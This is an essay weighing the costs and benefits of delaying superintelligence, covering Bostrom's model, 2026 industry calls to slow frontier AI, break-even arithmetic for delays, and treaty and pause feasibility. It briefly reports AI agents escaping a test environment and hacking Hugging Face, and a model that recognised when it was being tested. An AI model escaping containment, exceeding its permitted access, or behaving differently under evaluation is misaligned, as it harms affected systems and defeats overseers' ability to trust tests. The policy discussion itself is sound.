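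Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being instead of asking what they want. He expects that if someone asked ordinary people what chance of being killed by AI they would accept in return for living to 1,000, most wouldn't say 95%, 20% or even 1%. They would think the question was crazy. This is a believable guess. Telling people they're confused and would be better off with the gamble would be paternalistic, and Häggström rejects paternalism that comes with a 95% chance of killing everyone.

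In Bostrom's basic model, an immediate launch is optimal at a 95% risk only if safety research makes no, or almost no, progress. If the risk fell by 10% a year, the optimal wait would be 15.5 years.

Häggström's strongest point is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. The omission matters because the surgery comparison makes consent easy to take for granted. A heart patient chooses her operation, and her surgeon can't operate if she refuses, even if he thinks she is wrong.

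### What people want besides more years

Online critics raised the related objection that people alive today care about things that life-years don't measure. They want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and some want to live in a world they can understand. One critic compared the model to advice for someone who would kill anyone to live longer. That comparison goes too far, since the model counts every living person's life equally. But the critic was right that considering existing people's interests doesn't mean ignoring the future, because many of them care about it.

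Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that its implications were worth working out because it might form part of a more complicated view. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live. That is surely true, but governments could still give future generations much more weight than they have in the model.

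Even a modest concern for future generations changes the results considerably. One critic reran the model on the assumption that people would give up to 10% of their life expectancy, as Bostrom measures it, for the sake of all future generations. With Bostrom's original death rate, an initial risk of 20% and 10% yearly safety progress, the latest launch that stays within this limit comes after about 11 years, instead of the 8 months Bostrom recommends. The longer wait cuts the probability of catastrophe at launch by about two-thirds, from 18.6% to 6.4%.

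### Killing most people to extend the lives of a few

The critic who reran the model also noticed a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability of catastrophe stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The first calculation therefore treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option horrifying. But the critic argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

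Bostrom replied that the first calculation leaves out too much to show that either deal is acceptable. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing people at random and allowing technological progress to continue. The second deal would also divide people into winners and losers, which matters to anyone who cares about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

The critic answered that the problem remains in the later models, since they also recommend launching at substantial risks. In the example with a launch at 18.6% risk, the matching deal would kill about 1.5 billion people so that the rest could live much longer. Bostrom's point about inequality is a reason to object more to that deal than to the gamble, because in the gamble everyone faces the same risk, and either everyone lives or everyone dies.

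Bostrom's point about killing is less convincing. A government that decides not to interfere with AI companies might say it is only allowing progress to continue. The company that launches the system can't say this, because if the launch goes wrong, the company will have killed people who could otherwise have expected to live for decades.

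## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI and the price of a year's delay

Bostrom assumes in his model that someone can choose when to launch superintelligence. In 2026, some of the people closest to having that choice began saying publicly that they needed more time.

### Three requests for time

The idea of a pause first got wide attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months. The letter treated the loss to the public as small and described an "AI summer" in which everyone would enjoy the systems that already existed. The leading companies kept training new systems.

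In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks pausing in 2023 made little sense, because nobody knew how to use the time. Models then couldn't act or deceive well enough to teach researchers about the dangers of later ones. He compares working on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

The second request came from inside the industry on 28 July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, since competition keeps any one company or country from slowing alone, but they didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. They mentioned benefits only in general terms, and presented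 the option to buy time as a way of realizing AI's potential. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, points out that this wording let people sign whatever they thought about the size of the danger. The wording also let them sign without deciding how much delay would be too much.

A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace itself to give society time to adapt.

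Amodei made the third request in a September essay. He worried that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

Of the three, Amodei's essay has the most about the benefits people would miss. He repeats his hope that AI will cure most major diseases within a decade. He knows what a delay can do to a family, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He himself survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years before. But he doesn't estimate how many people would die in the extra year or two, or how much the delay would reduce the risk.

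### What the companies did

OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed some training. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security, then released the model, Astra, even though outside testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. Anthropic moved the main training of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*).

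On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law to make the rest of the industry do more. Among other things, the law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model could build its own successor without human involvement, and would let regulators block training that had outpaced its safeguards. Anthropic itself promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on better ones.

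Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) is scathing about the 14 days. Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thinks he should have said from 90 to 85. Even if six more generations of models follow, which he considers optimistic, the 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days.

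Outside evaluators also started work inside Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn, and Congress had several proposals before it to slow frontier AI or ban automated AI research (Rodriguez, *It's still up to us in 2027*). But model releases continued, and by late November OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 (thezvi, *AI #196*).

### The break-even for a year's delay

Since nobody who asked for time gave a price, here is a rough one. It is arithmetic, not a forecast.

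Worldwide, 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of humanity. Suppose AI would prevent all of these, so that delaying it by a year would mean 62 million more deaths. Among people alive today, the delay would still save more lives in expectation than it loses if it reduced the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.76 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold is 0.08 points.

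| Length of delay | Deaths from all causes | Break-even if AI would have prevented every death | Break-even if it would have prevented a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 7 million | 0.09 points | 0.009 points |
| One year | 62 million | 0.76 points | 0.08 points |
| Two years | 124 million | 1.5 points | 0.15 points |
| Ten years | 620 million | 7.6 points | 0.76 points |

Anthropic delayed its own work by six weeks, and the top row shows the loss if the whole field had waited that long. Amodei's upper figure was two years. If he put the danger at 10% and thought a two-year delay would halve it, the delay would reduce the danger by 5 percentage points, more than three times the largest possible loss.

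These figures are slightly too high, because AI would have saved the people who die waiting only if it hadn't killed everyone. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills us all at about 50%. If he is right, half of the price disappears. In general, the break-even cut in the catastrophe probability is

d × (1 − p) / (1 − d)

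where p is the catastrophe probability without a delay and d is the share of people who die because of the delay. It may be easier to judge as a share of the danger that the year has to remove:

| Catastrophe probability without a delay | If AI would have prevented every death | If it would have prevented a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% of the danger | 0.08% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 75% | 7.5% |
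| 0.5% | More than all of it | 15% |

Someone who puts the danger at 10% can accept all of Andreessen's hopes for medicine and still favor a year's delay, as long as the year removes at least a fourteenth of the danger, but someone who puts it at 0.5% should reject the same delay even if it made AI perfectly safe. The two may value patients' lives equally and disagree only about the danger. Someone else, like Barnett, might think waiting removes almost none of the danger, and then the delay isn't worth it at any probability in the table except perhaps the highest.

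Counting deaths treats every death as an equal loss, but most people who die in a given year are old. If AI added ten years to everyone's life, the average person would have 50 years left instead of 40. With a year's delay, 62 million people would lose ten years each, while in a catastrophe 8.2 billion people would lose 50 years each. The break-even for a year's delay would then fall to 0.15 percentage points. If AI ended aging, the old would lose about as many years as the young, and the break-even would return to 0.76 points.

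Counting future people also lowers the break-even, as it did in the island example. With 100 billion future people included, the break-even for a year's delay is about 0.06 points. With the numbers in Bostrom's 2003 paper, it is practically zero.

The loss from a year's delay is also probably well below what the first column of break-evens implies, because systems already built would stay in use during a slowdown. The calculation instead treats all of AI's benefits as delayed for the slowdown's full length.

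### Emma Pierson's choice

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist with a hereditary mutation, finds herself hoping for delays in AI. Her essay, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, appeared in The Atlantic in June 2026. Andreessen criticized it, which is consistent with his manifesto. By the manifesto's reasoning, the delays she hopes for will kill people, possibly including her.

Her preference is quite reasonable given her own numbers. Even if all of her one-in-four risk of breast cancer by the age of 40 fell within the next five years, she would face a risk of 5 percentage points a year. Suppose that one in five of these cancers would kill her, and that faster AI would prevent all of those deaths. A year's delay would then raise her chance of dying by one point. She should accept the delay out of self-interest alone if it cut the chance of catastrophe by slightly more than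 one point. That threshold is close to the one for humanity as a whole, although her risk of cancer is many times higher than most women's at her age.

The calculation is different for a patient who will die this year without a new treatment. Andreessen can fairly complain if anyone cites Pierson's essay as though she could accept the delay for that patient, but the patient also has no right to accept the risk on Pierson's behalf.

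In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, Teslo (2026) argues that people who fear AI are mostly afraid of losing their agency and sense of purpose, and that no cure will make up for that. She compares AI with nuclear power, which people came to hate as much for what they imagined about it as for its actual dangers. If she is right, advertising future cures won't win over many opponents. That doesn't make the opponents right, but people can reasonably care about more than staying alive, and the break-even calculation counts only deaths. If superintelligence killed no one but left people with no say over their future, many would consider that a catastrophe, and a delay that made it less likely would be worth more than the calculation shows.

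### A pause that achieves nothing

If AI is as dangerous after a year's delay as before it, the delay causes deaths without making anyone safer. The higher estimate is 62 million deaths, and the lower is 6.2 million. Much of the dispute in 2026 was about whether a delay would reduce the danger.

A company or country that stops alone can waste a pause. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes demanding that companies and countries stop even if their rivals continue. In thezvi's summary, Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on careful people being at the leading companies when superintelligence arrives. If they all resign, he argues, careless people will build it. In reply, thezvi says that resigning and raising the alarm obviously works.

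If one company stopped and the race didn't slow, this wouldn't harm patients much, because competitors would develop nearly the same medicines at nearly the same time. So the objection that stopping saves nobody and the objection that it kills patients can't both be very strong. Alexander's worry that stopping could increase the danger is more serious. If a careful company's departure raised the chance of catastrophe by even a tenth of a percentage point, the expected toll would be 8 million deaths.

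The United States would have the same problem if it stopped alone. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is much longer than America's lead over China, so he wants an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing. If "many years" meant ten, the highest break-even would be 7.6 points. That is a large reduction to expect from a pause, but Gan's model gives a 75% chance of losing control when it uses the judgments of the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works.

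#### China and the record of treaties

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and keep the country out of AI governance.

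The accusation has some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei wants to slow down without letting China overtake the US, and that he supports limits on the chips and chipmaking equipment China can buy. To Beijing, this could easily look like a plan to let the US slow down while holding China back. It is also a moral problem, since Chinese patients might wait longer for treatments partly to preserve an American lead.

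The Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that arms control treaties have a bad record. Five recognized states had nuclear weapons when the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty came into force, and four more have acquired them since. Most American allies chose not to build nuclear weapons because they trusted the United States to defend them, and the treaty didn't deter North Korea or Pakistan. The article also argues that it is too late to contain dangerous AI, because Chinese hackers have already used freely available models to attack Taiwanese government websites.

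Still, four new nuclear states in more than fifty years seems like a fairly good result, given that President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. If American protection explains much of the difference, an AI treaty would need similar inducements, which is a reason to design it carefully rather than give up. The free models are also much weaker than the systems a treaty would try to prevent. The comparison has another weakness that helps the critics, though, because the world has survived several countries ignoring the nuclear treaty but might not survive one country secretly building a superintelligence it couldn't control.

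Cheating matters more if nobody can detect it. In an interview for Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the company Gladstone AI, says the technology to confirm a Chinese halt doesn't exist yet. He thinks a formal treaty is hopeless because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to act only after an AI disaster, and imagines one in which 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die.

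The most criticized part of the drug law that followed thalidomide had little to do with how the drug hurt people, which is a warning against waiting for a disaster. Leaders who agreed to a pause in the weeks after a blackout might do no better unless somebody had already prepared the plans and the means of inspection. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for this preparation, which does not harm patients until a government uses it.

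A pause could also fail because of theft. According to thezvi, Christiano worries that if a company built a very powerful system and delayed its release, somebody would steal the system or the methods behind it. He would therefore pause progress on frontier algorithms now, until security and safety research catch up. This is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's advice to hurry to the final stage and wait there.

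#### If everyone paused together

Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wishes Amodei would say whether he'd support an indefinite pause that included everyone who mattered.

The question is a good one because it separates Amodei's reasons. If China paused too, the first would disappear. The second is the harm from delay, and the break-even suggests that this rules out a pause of a year or two only if the danger is small or waiting wouldn't reduce it. So Amodei would have to rely mostly on his third reason, that building AI safely is possible. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this, but thezvi can't find an explanation of why he believes it now. An indefinite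 pause would be harder to defend than a short one, because it might never end.

### A pause that never ends

On the day Amodei's second essay came out, wolajacy published a post arguing that a pause would probably bring on an AI winter. He thinks investors would lose interest, leaving only Moore's law, the long-run growth in computing power per dollar, to drive AI. In his view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a "moderate" risk of extinction, since everyone alive would eventually die without it.

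The harm a permanent halt would do to people alive today depends on how much longer AI would let them live. Suppose, as Bostrom does, that AI would stop aging and let people live another 1,400 years on average. A permanent halt would leave them with 40, which is nearly as large a loss as dying immediately. Each percentage point of risk that a pause becomes permanent would then cancel out almost a full point of reduction in the risk of catastrophe. If AI would only raise the average from 40 years to 50, people would lose ten years in a permanent halt and 50 in a catastrophe, so each point of risk that the pause becomes permanent would cancel out only a fifth of a point. The more people expect to gain from AI, the more they should worry about both a permanent halt and a catastrophe.

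Katja Grace, a researcher who has long argued for slowing AI down, thinks a stop wouldn't last. Wolajacy's own account partly supports her. If Moore's law continues, training a system of a given size will get cheaper every year, until a medium-sized company or a small country could afford to restart. Anyone who restarted first could also expect to make a great deal of money.

Wolajacy's best evidence that investors are easily scared is a recent crisis over Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to thezvi, the market fell so far that Trump stepped in to have Huang reinstated. Investors clearly did panic, but a president who intervenes to rescue share prices seems unlikely to let the whole industry decline for decades.

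A pause, then, seems more likely to end too soon than to never end, which is only partly good news for its supporters. If competition broke the agreement after one year but safety researchers needed five, people would have waited an extra year for AI's benefits and might get little in return. The industry could also restart with cheaper chips and more competitors, which Bostrom lists among the ways a pause can backfire.

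Hardly anyone prominent wants a permanent halt. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the strictest limits, would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created minds smarter than its own (Yudkowsky). Sanders's bill, at least as written, is an exception.

A pause is less likely to drag on if it comes with a clear condition for ending. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei suggests checkpoints where a model that reaches a certain level of capability can't advance until its developer shows that it has particular safety properties. He says researchers would use the time to build better monitoring and tests and to study what happens inside models, among other things. This resembles the plan Berg and his colleagues had in 1974. But the checkpoints depend on tests that work. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, so its good behavior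 was weak evidence that it was safe. If tests stay that unreliable, unsafe models might pass the checkpoints, or regulators might never let any model through.

### Slowing some kinds of AI and not others

One compromise is to slow the dangerous systems and speed up the useful ones. Thayer (2026), in *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*, wants to shift AI development from self-improvement toward curing cancer. Fist and Khan propose a more detailed version, in which we would prepare to slow automated AI research, the part they consider most dangerous. They think that with good preparation, AI's other abilities might advance faster and spread more widely than they do today. If that worked, patients might lose nothing from the slowdown.

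Whether it could work depends on which kind of AI would produce the cures. Slow Boring's *Can AI Cure Cancer?*, a summary of a live debate, distinguishes three possibilities. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has in mind specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Greg Brockman of OpenAI describes a man who used ChatGPT to find the people and techniques to treat his dog's cancer. Amodei is counting on models that train better models until one can solve nearly everything.

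A slowdown of frontier AI would affect these cases very differently. Governments could pay for more tools like AlphaFold during a pause, and the dog's owner could keep using ChatGPT. But Amodei's route depends on the self-improvement that Fist and Khan want to be able to slow, so it can't be separated from the danger. Barnett expects the big gains to come from general-purpose agents, so on his view, too, the compromise would give up most of the benefit.

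The journalist Kelsey Piper, who took part in the debate, doubts that the large language models behind chatbots will speed up progress much. She expects cancer treatment to keep improving at about the rate of the last 40 years, because these models do best where someone can easily check the answer, which is often impossible in cancer biology.

Other obstacles have little to do with AI. In *F Cancer*, Marcus discusses an essay by the physician Emilia Javorsky, who says new antibiotics make little money because doctors have to use them sparingly. She also describes tanespimycin, a drug that was hard to make and had little time left on its patent, so further investment was difficult to justify. A longer patent or a public grant might have fixed that in a way a smarter model couldn't. Governments could make such changes during a pause, and the lives saved would offset some of the harm of waiting.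 But Marcus thinks Javorsky underrates better algorithms, and that beating cancer will also take AI that reasons much better about chemistry and biology than today's models can.

The separation can also fail in the other direction, because some medical AI is itself dangerous. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Fist and Khan's essay, loves AI but thinks there is a substantial chance that it will kill most people within a decade or two by designing viruses. He notes that AI can already design viruses not found in nature. Researchers might want that ability for gene therapy or vaccines. Speeding up everything labeled medical would speed this up too, so a sensible policy would have to treat software that reads breast scans differently from software that writes viral genomes.

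Safety research is even harder to separate from the rest. Amodei calls current models a "gold mine" of insight into how AI goes wrong, and expects AI to be among the best defenses against other AI. A model that can find flaws in another model's training can probably help design a better one too. Anthropic's 14-day rule is meant to get around this by restricting how people use a model rather than its capabilities. During those two weeks, the company could still use a new model to look for security holes, or let biologists use it, as long as nobody used it to improve future models.

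Someone has to check that people follow a rule like that, and an outsider may struggle to tell whether an engineer is testing a training method for safety or for speed. Embedded evaluators could help if they saw everything an employee sees. According to thezvi, the companies want to protect their intellectual property, so they aren't giving evaluators quite that much access.
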